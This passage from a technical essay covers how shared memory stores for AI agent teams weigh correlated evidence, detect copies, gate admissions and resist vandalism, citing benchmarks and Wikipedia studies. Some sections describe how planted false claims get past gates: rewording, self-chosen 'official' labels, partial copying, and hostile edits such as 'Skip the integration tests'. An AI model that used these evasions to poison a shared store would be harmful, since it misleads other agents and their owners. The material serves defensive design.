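| The first team's tests deadlock and its agent writes the lesson | None beyond the starting point, since this run inspired the lesson | 10%, very low |
| Five agents run their tests serially and succeed | None, since they would succeed either way | 10%, very low |
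| Parallel tests pass on driver 5.0 with sixteen cores | None, since the run is outside the conditions | 10%, very low |
| A new team's parallel tests deadlock within the conditions | One pass | 31%, low |
| Another team's parallel tests do the same | Second pass | 64%, moderate |

A "pass" here means the lesson passed, although the software tests deadlocked. If a third team ran parallel tests under the same conditions without trouble, confidence would return to 31%.

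The 64% also depends on the two new runs being independent. If both teams relied on a faulty deadlock message from driver 4.1, both runs could be wrong for the same reason.

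## Counting independent support instead of repetitions

The test lesson's 64% assumes independent support, meaning the errors in one run do not come from a source the store has already counted. If they do, the store counts one piece of evidence twice.

### How five agents can make one observation

Suppose five agents report that parallel tests deadlock on driver 4.1. Even if the claim is false, they might agree because they share one or more of the following.

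| What they share | How it produces agreement | What would add support |
|---|---|---|
| A source | All five read the first team's log | A log from another run |
| An entry | Each agent reread its own team's entry and repeated it | A new parallel run |
| A prompt | The instructions mention deadlocks, so the agents take any slow run for one | An agent that reads the log without that hint |
| A tool | Driver 4.1 reports slow queries as deadlocks | A look at the locks in the database itself |
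| A base model | The same model misreads the same line of the log each time | A person, or a program that parses the log |

Switching to another company's model does not solve the last problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

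Voting does not remove shared errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

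Some models also give copies too much weight when they read them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models news reports containing false claims about invented people, so the reports were the only evidence the models had. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Llama 3.2's acceptance rose from 6% to 71%. A note explaining that all the reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model, though it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero. These are older models, and some newer ones handle copies much better.

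### Circular sourcing

A claim can become its own source. On 8 February 2009, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous editor added "Wilhelm" to the long list of first names in his Wikipedia entry. According to The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media*, the newspaper Bild printed the false name, and the prankster counted scores of other outlets that had used it without checking.

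Another editor then removed the name and asked for proof. The Slashdot post *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself* describes how somebody found the proof in an article on the news site spiegel.de, whose writer had apparently looked the name up on Wikipedia. "Wilhelm" went back into the entry with a press citation. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) reports that the correct name later returned.

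The same loop could form in a shared store. One agent copies the entry "Always run tests serially" into a team handbook, another deletes the entry for lack of evidence, and a third restores it and cites the handbook. Lineage fields reveal the loop if the handbook has them too. If it doesn't, dates can help, because a handbook page written after the entry may have been copied from it. When a report descends from an entry, only new tests in the report should count as support for that entry.

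### What correlated reports are worth

Most cases fall between exact copies and fully independent reports. Suppose k agents each estimate a number, such as the length of a test run. Each estimate's error has variance v, and the errors of any two estimates have correlation r. The average of the k estimates then has an error variance of v[1 + (k − 1)r]/k. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the k reports are worth:

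effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Five reports with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones (5/4.2). Adding more barely helps, because even a million reports at that correlation are worth less than 1.25 independent ones (1/0.8).

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula is exact if the errors are normally distributed, with equal variances and equal correlations. Otherwise it is an approximation.

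Bara also tested what happens when a system ignores the correlation. A small language model read memos about invented companies and estimated their revenue. Each memo was somewhat inaccurate, as a real source might be. The system combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. With 16 reports from 16 different memos, the figure was 93%.

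The model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo. Bara's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.81 between reports on the same memo, so the 32 reports provided only as much evidence as about 1.2 independent reports. If the reading mistakes had been independent, the correlation would have been 0.33, and the reports would have been equivalent to nearly 3 independent ones.

Yes-or-no claims need a different calculation. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and six reports support it, each from a reporter who is right 65% of the time. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, so six multiply them by 41, which gives a probability of 0.98. If the six are copies from two sources, only two reports count. The odds are then 3.4 to 1 and the probability is 0.78.

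In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate exact values for the cases in between. Each of their two sources produces three reports, and the correlation describes how often reports from the same source are right or wrong together. The last column applies their weights to the example.

| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability when all six agree |
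|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 0.78 |

The formula for normal errors would give 1.88 and 1.36 in the middle rows, so it is slightly too generous here.

### Finding copies when nobody recorded them

An agent cannot tell from the text of two reports alone whether one copies the other. Suppose two identical reports support a claim that started at even odds, and each report is right 70% of the time. The claim's probability is then 0.70 if one report is a copy and about 0.84 if the two are independent. Bara proves that no rule that uses only the reports can give the right answer in both cases.

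Comparing wording is a poor substitute for tracking where each text came from. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. In Bara's test of a program that groups similar explanations, changing only the style of the explanations changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while increasing the number of real sources from one to four changed it by 0.04.

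Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) looked for copying among databases that answer the same questions. Two good sources will often agree without copying because each question has only one right answer. There are many possible wrong answers, so when two sources repeatedly give the same wrong one, there has probably been copying.

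With the settings used for a test on real data, each shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by five. The right answers aren't known at first, so the method alternates between estimating which sources copied and voting again with the copies discounted.

In their small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copy from a third, and a plain majority vote gets the employer wrong for three researchers. Discounting the copies corrects two of these errors, and also giving more weight to the more accurate sources corrects the last one.

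The test on real data used author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online bookstores. On 100 books that the researchers checked against the covers, a plain vote was right 71% of the time. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and the best version, which also used each store's accuracy and the similarity of the lists, reached 89%.

The method needs sources that answer many of the same questions, but only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores had ten or more books in common. It also needs questions with several possible wrong answers. If there were only one, as with "worked" or "failed", a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400. Li, Dong and colleagues write in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that looking for copies could also make the search for true values ten to a hundred times slower.

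Copiers can also avoid detection by copying only some of their answers. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of liars who tried to plant one false value among 25 other sources. If the liars copied all their other answers from one another, even 1,000 of them failed. But six succeeded when they copied only half of those answers and filled in the rest at random, because this made them look independent.

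Agents with the same base model may make the same mistakes without copying each other. The method would probably mislabel them as copiers, but it would still be right to discount their agreement.

### When counting each source once makes an estimate worse

A simple remedy is to tell the model that reads the reports to count each source once. This works for exact copies. When Metales and colleagues showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies, the share of planted lies it accepted fell from more than half to 9%. But reports from one source can also carry separate information, as when they describe two runs on the same machine, and counting that source once discards evidence.

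Shao and colleagues measured this loss. In each of 2,976 invented cases, a model received six reports from two sources and estimated the probability that a hidden yes-or-no value was "yes". The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source were correlated, so every case had an exact answer. Each model answered once without help and once with an instruction to use only the earliest original report from each source, though all six reports stayed in the prompt.

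Before running any model, the researchers calculated how well different rules would do if a program followed them perfectly. They measured error as the average squared distance from the exact probability.

| Correlation within a source | Earliest report from each source | Majority of each source | Every report counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
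| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |

A knowledge base can count a source once by keeping only its earliest report or by taking the majority of its reports. Both methods are exact if the reports are copies and lose information otherwise. Taking the majority loses less because, with three reports, the earliest may disagree with the other two.

The models' results show that a model can follow the rule without benefiting from it. A positive number means the instruction brought the model's estimates closer to the exact answer.

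| Model | Answers that matched the rule, independent reports | Gain, independent reports | Gain, copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | +0.014 | +0.003 |

Opus and Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction, so following it perfectly could only add the rule's own error. Haiku tended to overcount, giving three agreeing copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports. The instruction therefore helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent.

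Luna's answers improved with independent reports, though they mostly didn't follow the rule. They matched the rule's answer 165 times, but in 164 of those cases that answer was the starting probability stated in the prompt, which Luna often repeated anyway. Luna's small gain with copies could be due to chance.

These comparisons between models were descriptive. Shao and colleagues had also registered two tests in advance. One showed that the models on average adjusted the weight they gave reports to the correlation, mainly because of Opus and Sol. The other showed that listing reports under source headings helped about equally with copies and with independent reports. The headings reduced the average error by less than 0.002 in either case, so changing the layout alone does little to improve accuracy.

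A gentler note told the models that copies add nothing and that different original reports may add something, and asked them to avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note was safer, with a worst result of a 0.0002 loss, but it reduced Haiku's error on copies by only 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the stricter instruction.

The exact correlation will rarely be available in a real store. In an exploratory test, the researchers described it only in words and withheld some of the other figures. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 with the full figures. Some of that drop was inevitable, since the models no longer had the information needed to calculate the answer.

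Owners should therefore test any such instruction on the model that will use it. They can run the model with and without the instruction on claims they already know to be true or false, then compare the Brier scores. The instruction is worth keeping only if the scores clearly improve. They should repeat the test whenever they change the model or the prompt.

### A procedure for shared stores

The experiments support a middle course between counting every report and counting one per source:

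1. Group reports by the observation they descend from, using links that software recorded. Put all reports without a recorded lineage in one group, so that nobody gains weight by leaving out a source.
2. Discount within each group. A copy or a paraphrase adds nothing, and a second reading of the same log usually adds little.
3. Check whether different groups share a tool, prompt or base model, and discount their agreement too.
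4. Keep every report visible, with its group and its weight. If the grouping proves wrong, someone can redo it, and a discounted report may still mention a condition that the others left out.

An admission policy can then use the discounted total instead of the number of reports. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, and the third step depends on someone noticing what the groups have in common.

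The discount can come from the store's own records. Suppose thorough checks show that 20% of test results are wrong, and that two results from runs with the same driver are both wrong 13.6% of the time. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong 4% of the time. The correlation between errors is the excess over 4% divided by 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.096/0.16 = 0.6.

For the test lesson, two runs with driver 4.1 would both support a true lesson 73.6% of the time and a false one 13.6% of the time. Together they multiply the odds by 5.4 instead of 16, so confidence rises from 10% to 38% instead of 64%, and the grade is low instead of moderate.

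In Shao and colleagues' model of a shared source, a hundred more deadlock reports from the same driver would leave confidence at about 38%, because the driver's message could be wrong every time. If one equally reliable check read the locks directly from the database and found a deadlock, confidence would rise to 71%.

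## Deciding what enters the shared store

At 71% confidence, the test lesson is probably right, but about three in ten entries with that rating would be wrong. The store's owners have to decide how many agents to expose to that risk. Letting a candidate entry into the store is called admission, and the owners need more options than accepting or rejecting it.

| Decision | Who can read the entry | What happens next |
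|---|---|---|
| Keep private | The agent that wrote it | Nothing, unless new evidence arrives |
| Ask for evidence | The agent that wrote it | The agent supplies a missing log or runs a new test |
| Send to review | The writer and a reviewer | A person decides |
| Admit to a team | That team's agents | Agents use it and report results |
| Admit to all | Every agent with access | Agents use it and report results |

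An admission decision can go wrong by letting in a false entry or refusing a true one. The false admission rate is the share of false candidates that get in. A store that admits nothing has a rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside the share of true candidates that get in.

Some entries must stay private even if they are true. The system in *Who Remembers What?* (2026) splits each log into reusable and protected material and gives each part to a separate writer. Software labels each entry by the part it came from, so a writer that has seen protected material never writes a shared entry. This protects privacy without relying on a model to label its own work, but it does not check whether the entries are true.

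### NELL's drift

In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that read web pages around the clock and promoted its own findings to beliefs. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes NELL's first 67 days.

NELL had four components that proposed candidate facts. One learned phrases such as "mayor of X", one mined lists and tables on web pages, one analyzed the form of words, and one inferred new facts from stored ones. NELL promoted a candidate to a belief if one component assigned it a confidence above 90%, or if several components proposed it with lower confidence. It never demoted a belief, and it retrained the components on the promoted beliefs before starting the next round.

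NELL promoted 242,453 beliefs, of which about 74% were correct. In samples of 100 beliefs from each third of the run, precision (the share that were correct) fell from 90% to 71% and then 57%. It fell partly because the easy facts ran out and partly because NELL learned from its earlier mistakes and so made more.

For example, NELL had correctly stored cookies as a baked good. From pages about web browsers, its phrase component learned that baked goods appear in the pattern "X are enabled in", and it proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The word-form component had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" name baked goods, so it supported the proposal. NELL counted the two components as separate sources and promoted the claim, although both had learned their mistake from the same entry.

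In Carnegie Mellon's NELL, such errors set off a chain of others in the same category, and the team began to spend a few minutes every two weeks correcting them. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that re-evaluated its beliefs in every round and could delete them. By July 2017, it held about 117 million beliefs but rated only 3% of them as high-confidence. Its reading accuracy had improved over the years, though it still confidently classified phrases like "cloud layer" as positions in a sports team.

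### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests admission policies on teams of language-model agents. In each episode of its Correlated Promotion Benchmark, six agents work for six rounds. They receive short documents about invented events, read the shared store and propose one-sentence claims with citations. The policy determines which claims enter the store. At the end, a reader answers a question using only the store.

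In one episode, two agents receive conflicting reports about who a county board appointed as its head. Two rounds later, a third agent receives an official record that resolves the conflict. The researchers wrote every document, so they know which claims are true and which sources copy others, but the policies don't have access to this information.

They ran 100 episodes with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. Two of the eight policies were the extremes of admitting nothing and admitting everything. The other six worked as follows:

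- A majority vote admits a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing in view contradicts it.
- A language model acts as judge and reads the claim, its sources and the existing entries.
- A source-type gate admits recent claims from authoritative sources, such as official registers, unless something contradicts them.
- Three policies discount copies. They include the copy-detection method that Dong and colleagues tested on bookstores.

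The table gives the range across the four models.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Reader gave the false answer | Reader gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Source-type gate | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |
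| Discounting copies | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 13–17% |

The policies that discounted copies rejected most false claims but an even larger share of true ones. These policies check for support from separate sources, and a new discovery usually has only one. The first team's deadlock finding would have failed the same test.

A low false admission rate doesn't guarantee that readers will avoid false answers. With Llama agents, the majority vote admitted only 11% of false claims, yet readers gave the false answer 45% of the time, almost as often as with no gate (47%). The agents kept proposing the same falsehoods in new words, and one admitted version was enough to mislead the reader. Owners should therefore also count how many distinct false claims get in, regardless of how many times agents submit each one.

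When the store held a false entry and no competing true one, readers repeated the false entry in 97% to 99% of cases. This is partly because their instructions described the entries as vetted and told them to use nothing else. An agent that can run a test or search the web might do better. But many agents will treat the store's entries as vetted and use nothing else, so the check on new entries may be the last one.

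When the store held one false entry and one true one, readers gave only the false answer in 24 of 160 cases and named both answers in another 46. Refusing a true entry therefore wastes knowledge and can also deprive readers of a reason to doubt a false one. However, all of these cases came from one type of scenario, and the true entry protected readers less as false entries accumulated.

### How false claims got past the gates

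The source-type gate did best overall, but its success depended on the labels. Readers gave the true answer 90% of the time in scenarios with an official record, but never in scenarios that combined two ordinary facts, because the gate had admitted nothing useful.

Li and colleagues then gave one agent a false claim and a second source that copied it. The table shows how often readers later gave the false answer.

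| Policy | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labeled as an official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Model as judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Independence vote | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source-type gate | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect knowledge of copying | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The independence vote, one of the policies that discount copies, compares wording, so the claim got through once it was reworded. The source-type gate used the label instead of the wording. In a store with such a gate, software must set the label from the document's actual origin, because a writer that can choose its own label can get past the gate. The next section covers writers who would do this on purpose.

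The policy in the last row used perfect knowledge taken from the researchers' own scripts, which no real policy would have. Even so, when a false claim had two truly independent sources, the policy admitted it in 95% of episodes, compared with 90% for true claims. The researchers had planted those false claims, so the result does not measure how often independent sources agree on a falsehood in practice. It does show that removing copies only corrects the count of the evidence, and that the reliability of each source still has to be assessed separately.

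Two published components performed poorly. Mem0, a deployed memory layer, merges duplicates as it writes, but it mostly merged new false claims into false entries already in the store. A-MemGuard, a defence against poisoned memories, checks whether a candidate entry is consistent with its sources and with similar entries. It rejected between 0% and 18% of false claims, because most came with a supporting source.

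*When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) argues that a gate should check whether a candidate is faithful to its source instead of predicting whether it will be useful. Nobody knows the future queries when an entry is written, and a fabricated claim may look useful. Checking faithfulness is a sensible first step because the software already has the source, but A-MemGuard's results show that this check isn't enough on its own.

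In one test, reading the store made Claude's agents repeat themselves but added few new errors. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading it, claims per episode fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but false entries across 60 episodes fell only from 28 to 27. That test admitted every claim, however, so it can't show whether the extra agreement would get false claims past a gate that counts votes.

Better rules may also be possible. On 400 separate test cases built mostly from public fact-checking data, the best hand-written rule chose the right action 37% of the time, and the judges 41% to 48%. Two simple statistical models trained on 600 similar cases reached about 65%. Owners who record their reviewers' decisions could train a similar model, though it would need the full evidence behind each candidate.

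### GovMem and the human reviewer

In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) tested policies that send difficult cases to people. Their system, GovMem, groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, looks for counterevidence, and checks the conditions under which the claim holds. It then promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to review. The benchmark had no human reviewers, so sending a claim to review had the same effect as rejecting it.

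On synthetic data, GovMem reduced the share of promoted entries that were false from 60% to 4%, and sent only 15% of candidates to review. Real logs were much harder. The researchers took 120 candidates from 79 recorded runs and their own project reports, and people judged 67 of them safe to promote. A simpler policy that checked only the number of sources and the scope promoted 105, of which 37.1% were unsafe. GovMem promoted 31, of which one was unsafe (3.2%), but sent 83 (69%) to review.

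A cruder rule did almost as well with less work. It sent every candidate with correlated evidence to review and applied the simple check to the rest. Of the entries it promoted, 3.3% were unsafe. It sent 49% of all candidates to review. It promoted 88% of the safe candidates without human help, compared with 45% for GovMem.

GovMem's figures are fragile because they depend on a single unsafe entry. On the 35 candidates held back for testing, the unsafe share was 11.1%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 37.5%.

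An outside test went worse. From public logs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, the researchers selected 133 candidates for close human review, including 11 that had passed an automatic verification check and 72 that GovMem's method had promoted. The reviewers judged none safe to admit automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed verification, and left 19 for further review. Some candidates presented routine output from a test program as proof that a lesson was correct. Others were file listings, failed edits or an agent's account of its own debugging.

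The researchers chose many of these candidates because they looked suspicious, so the result does not mean agents never write good lessons. But it shows that a log can contain "tests passed" without supporting the claim it accompanies.

Human review is also an imperfect standard. Working separately, the two reviewers gave the same verdict on only 78 of the 133 candidates. Most of their disagreements were over whether to reject a candidate or leave it for review, and they never both judged a candidate safe.

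### Two meanings of a false-promotion figure

GovMem's 3.2% is not comparable with the 12% to 16% for the source-type gate because the two figures measure different things. Qi and colleagues report the share of admitted entries that were unsafe, while Li and colleagues report the false admission rate, which is the share of false claims proposed by agents that were admitted.

The counts from the 120 candidates give each policy's false admission rate, the share of unsafe candidates it promoted. The simple policy promoted 39 of the 53 unsafe candidates, a rate of 74%, and these made up 37% of the 105 candidates it promoted. GovMem promoted one of the 53, a rate of 1.9%.

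The difference grows when most candidates are false. With Qwen agents, the source-type gate admitted 16% of false claims and 48% of true ones. If only 100 of 1,000 candidates were true, the same rates would admit about 145 false entries and 48 true ones. The false admission rate would still be 16%, but three quarters of the admitted entries would be false. Owners need the false admission rate to compare gates, but they also need the share of false entries to know how much of what their agents read is false.

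### Reviewing 1,000 candidates a day

The table scales the results for the 120 candidates up to a store that receives 1,000 a day, allowing five minutes per review. That is probably too little time for a reviewer who has to open a log.

| Policy | Sent to review | Hours of review | Safe entries admitted automatically | Unsafe entries admitted automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 0 | 0 | 558 | 442 |
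| Count distinct sources | 0 | 0 | 550 | 367 |
| Check sources and scope | 42 | 3.5 | 550 | 325 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 375 | 31 | 542 | 58 |
| Review all correlated evidence | 492 | 41 | 492 | 17 |
| GovMem | 692 | 58 | 250 | 8 |

If each person can review for six hours a day, GovMem needs about ten reviewers and the correlated-evidence rule needs about seven. These figures cover only the first review, and a second reviewer for each item would double them.

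The table also shows how much extra review time it takes to keep out each additional unsafe entry. Replacing the sources-and-scope check with the GPT-5.5 judge takes 1.25 more reviews, or about six minutes, per unsafe entry kept out. Moving from the judge to the correlated-evidence rule takes about 14 minutes, and moving from that rule to GovMem takes two hours. The last figure is very uncertain because it comes from a difference of one candidate in the original 120, but the steep rise in review time is clear.

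A review team that is too small creates a queue. If the correlated-evidence rule sends 492 candidates a day to reviewers who can handle 300, the queue grows by 192 a day and reaches 5,760 after 30 days. Candidates in the queue have to stay private. If the store admits them after a time limit, it will eventually admit everything.

Grouping restatements of the same claim could shorten the review queue, since a reviewer could judge each group together. Without a gate, Llama's agents proposed 7.35 false claims per episode and Qwen's proposed 0.62, mostly because Llama's agents repeated themselves. Each group has to keep every version, because a filter that discards near-duplicates can also block a correction, as the section on corrections explains.

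### Choosing by cost and reach

How much review an entry gets should depend on how likely it is to be wrong, how many agents will act on it, and how much harm results each time one does. "Always run tests serially" wasted five hours of the second team's time each day, so two hours of review would have been recovered within the first day. A private note about how to format a file doesn't justify two hours of review.

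| Reach | Mistakes are easy to notice and undo | Mistakes are silent, costly or irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Keep private, with the log | Keep private and mark as untested |
| One team | Admit if the log supports the claim and the entry states its conditions | Also send to review if the evidence is correlated |
| All agents | Also require one independent test | Require independent tests and a person's approval |

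The correlated-evidence rule is the best starting point in these studies for most shared entries. GovMem's extra 200 reviews a day are justified only where one bad entry could do serious damage. A language model judge could sort the queue, but results varied too much between models for it to make the final decision on entries that could do such damage.

Admission should also come in stages. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates recording an observation from committing it as a belief. A new record starts as tentative, and other agents normally can't see it. It becomes committed only after passing checks on its evidence, dates, conflicts and parent entries. If two equally authoritative sources disagree, the record goes into quarantine for review. A failed record carries a machine-readable reason, so an agent can find out what evidence is missing.

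The gate has to run again whenever an owner shares an entry more widely, because a wrong entry can do more harm when more agents read it. Approval for five agents on driver 4.1 is weak evidence that the entry is right for 200 agents on other versions.

### The test lesson at the gate

The first agent submits "Always run tests serially" for every agent to read. The software finds no usable scope conditions and requests evidence. The agent resubmits the lesson with driver 4.1, two cores and a real database as its conditions, and links to both logs.

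The log supports the new wording, but there has been only one deadlock, and confidence is 10%. A mistake would also go unnoticed. The store admits the entry and marks it as very low confidence. For now, only the first team can read it, because that team has exactly the machine the entry describes.

Then two other teams report deadlocks under the same conditions. A majority vote would admit the lesson to the store for everyone. So would a policy that only removes duplicate reports, since the teams have separate logs. A source-type gate might also admit it if the driver's error messages counted as authoritative. The correlated-evidence rule sends the candidate to a person because all the reports rely on driver 4.1. After the discount for the shared driver, confidence in the lesson is 38%.

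The reviewer asks for a direct check of the database's locks. An agent runs the check and finds a deadlock, which raises confidence to 71%. The reviewer then admits the lesson to the shared store for all agents to read, along with the conditions under which it applies and a link to the parallel run that passed on driver 5.0.

If the agent had found slow queries but no deadlock, the reviewer would have rejected the lesson. The store would then keep the rejection and its reason where the gate can find them, so that the next agent to see the driver's message does not repeat the process.

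## Catching vandalism and hostile edits

The agent that submitted the lesson about testing and the teams that confirmed it were honest, but the next edit may come from someone who wants other agents to fail. If that person changes the entry to "Skip the integration tests", the new wording keeps the old entry's grade, evidence links and readers unless the software resets them.

Wikipedia has dealt with vandalism and hostile edits since 2001. Almost anyone can edit almost any page, and readers see most changes immediately. Researchers have measured how well its defences work, so it is a useful, though limited, model for shared knowledge bases.

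### How an open encyclopedia stays usable

Wikipedia keeps every revision of every page, so an editor can undo a bad edit by restoring an earlier revision, which is called a revert. Reverting takes a few clicks, so it is usually less work than making the bad edit.

Wikipedia editors catch vandalism by keeping watchlists, which show them each change to the pages they care about. Other volunteers patrol a feed of recent changes across the whole site. An edit filter checks each edit against set conditions and can block or log it, while bots revert obvious vandalism after it appears. Administrators can also protect a page so that only some users may edit it. English Wikipedia had nearly 300,000 periods of page protection between September 2008 and January 2015.

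### How much damage readers see

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, measured damage by how many people saw it. They used traffic data to estimate how often readers had viewed each of 57.6 million revisions made between September 2002 and October 2006. Their software counted a revision as damaged if someone later reverted it with a comment about vandalism or with an anti-vandalism tool.

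About 5% of revisions were damaged, but only 188 million of 51 billion page views, or about one in 270, showed a damaged page. Most incidents ended quickly, but a few lasted long enough to reach thousands of readers.

| Estimated views before repair | Share of 2.1 million incidents |
|---|---|
| One at most | 42% |
| More than 100 | 11% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.75% |
| More than 10,000 | 0.06% |

The risk of seeing a damaged page was growing, and by October 2006 it had reached one view in 150. The exponential growth seemed to have stopped that summer, when bots that revert vandalism came into wide use.

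These figures are probably too low. Three people judged a sample of reverted revisions. By their judgment, the software had flagged 62% of the damaged ones, and 23% of the revisions it flagged were not damaged, so the sample contained about a quarter more damage than the software reported. The method also misses any damage that nobody reverted, including falsehoods that no editor noticed.

Falsehoods are also the hardest damage to recognise. The judges classified 53% of 308 incidents as nonsense, 28% as offensive text and 20% as misinformation, with some incidents in more than one category. At least one judge saw misinformation in 126 incidents, but all three agreed on only 28 of them.

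A 2009 study in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, found the same pattern in repair times, with a median of four minutes but some subtle vandalism lasting months or years. In the best-known case, the article on the journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him for months to the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

Vandalism can last for hours even on a popular page. In January 2006, someone deleted the whole text of the Wikipedia article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. Priedhorsky and colleagues point out that people edited this article only once every 19 days, so its many readers may not have included any editors. Across Wikipedia, they found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it.

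A repair can also be incomplete. In October 2005, a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with false text. The next day, someone removed the false text but did not restore the introduction, which stayed missing through five more revisions until February 2006. Restoring the last good revision would have fixed both problems.

### What bots add

*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that ClueBot NG, a machine-learning bot, reverted more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month in 2012, with a median delay of five seconds. It adds that such bots catch only the most blatant cases.

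In the first half of 2011, the bot went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments and found that the time to revert an edit almost doubled while the bot was down. People and other tools eventually reverted the damage, so the bot mainly made reverts faster.

Reverting hostile edits quickly matters more in a shared store. Suppose 200 agents each read the test lesson once an hour. A hostile edit that lasts four minutes reaches about 13 of them, and one that lasts eight reaches about 27. If a bot reverts the edit in five seconds, it will most likely reach none. But "Skip the integration tests" is a fluent, relevant sentence, and a filter that looks for blatant vandalism would probably let it through.

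### Reputation from surviving text

In 2007, Adler and de Alfaro developed a reputation system that uses Wikipedia's edit history to rate authors by whether later editors keep their changes. As Priedhorsky and colleagues describe the system, a change counts as short-lived if later editors undo at least 80% of it within a few edits. These ratings predicted well whether an author's text would survive.

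We can calculate the share of an edit that survives from the edit distance d, the number of words someone must add or delete to turn one version into another. The calculation uses the version before the edit, the one just after it, and a later one.

share kept = ½ + [d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / [2 × d(before, after)]

Suppose an author adds ten words and a later editor deletes eight of them. The later version differs by two words from the text before the addition and by eight words from the text after it. The share kept is ½ + (2 − 8)/20, or 20%, so the change is short-lived. If someone also adds fifty words elsewhere, both distances grow by fifty and the share stays at 20%.

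Priedhorsky and colleagues also counted readers, giving an author one credit each time someone viewed a page containing a word that the author wrote. The most active 0.1% of editors earned 44% of the credits. In a shared store, the same count would show which agents' accounts could do the most damage if someone took them over.

An entry's survival is much weaker evidence in a shared store because agents can use the entry without examining it. Five agents followed "Always run tests serially" and left it unchanged, so its author would have had a perfect survival score.

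An entry may also be removed through no fault of its author. A team that upgrades to driver 5.0 may replace an entry that was right for driver 4.1, and the entry's author should not lose reputation for that. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* makes a similar point about Wikipedia, where bots often revert each other as part of routine maintenance. An earlier study had treated those reverts as signs of conflict. The store should therefore record a reason for each removal, such as "false", "outdated" or "hostile", and only some reasons should affect the author's rating.

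### The cost of strict filters

Strict defences also reject good work. Halfaker and colleagues studied what happened to new Wikipedia editors as quality control tightened. For each half-year between 2001 and 2011, volunteers rated the first editing sessions of 100 randomly chosen newcomers, without seeing the dates. The researchers then followed those who had edited in good faith.

| | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
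|---|---|---|
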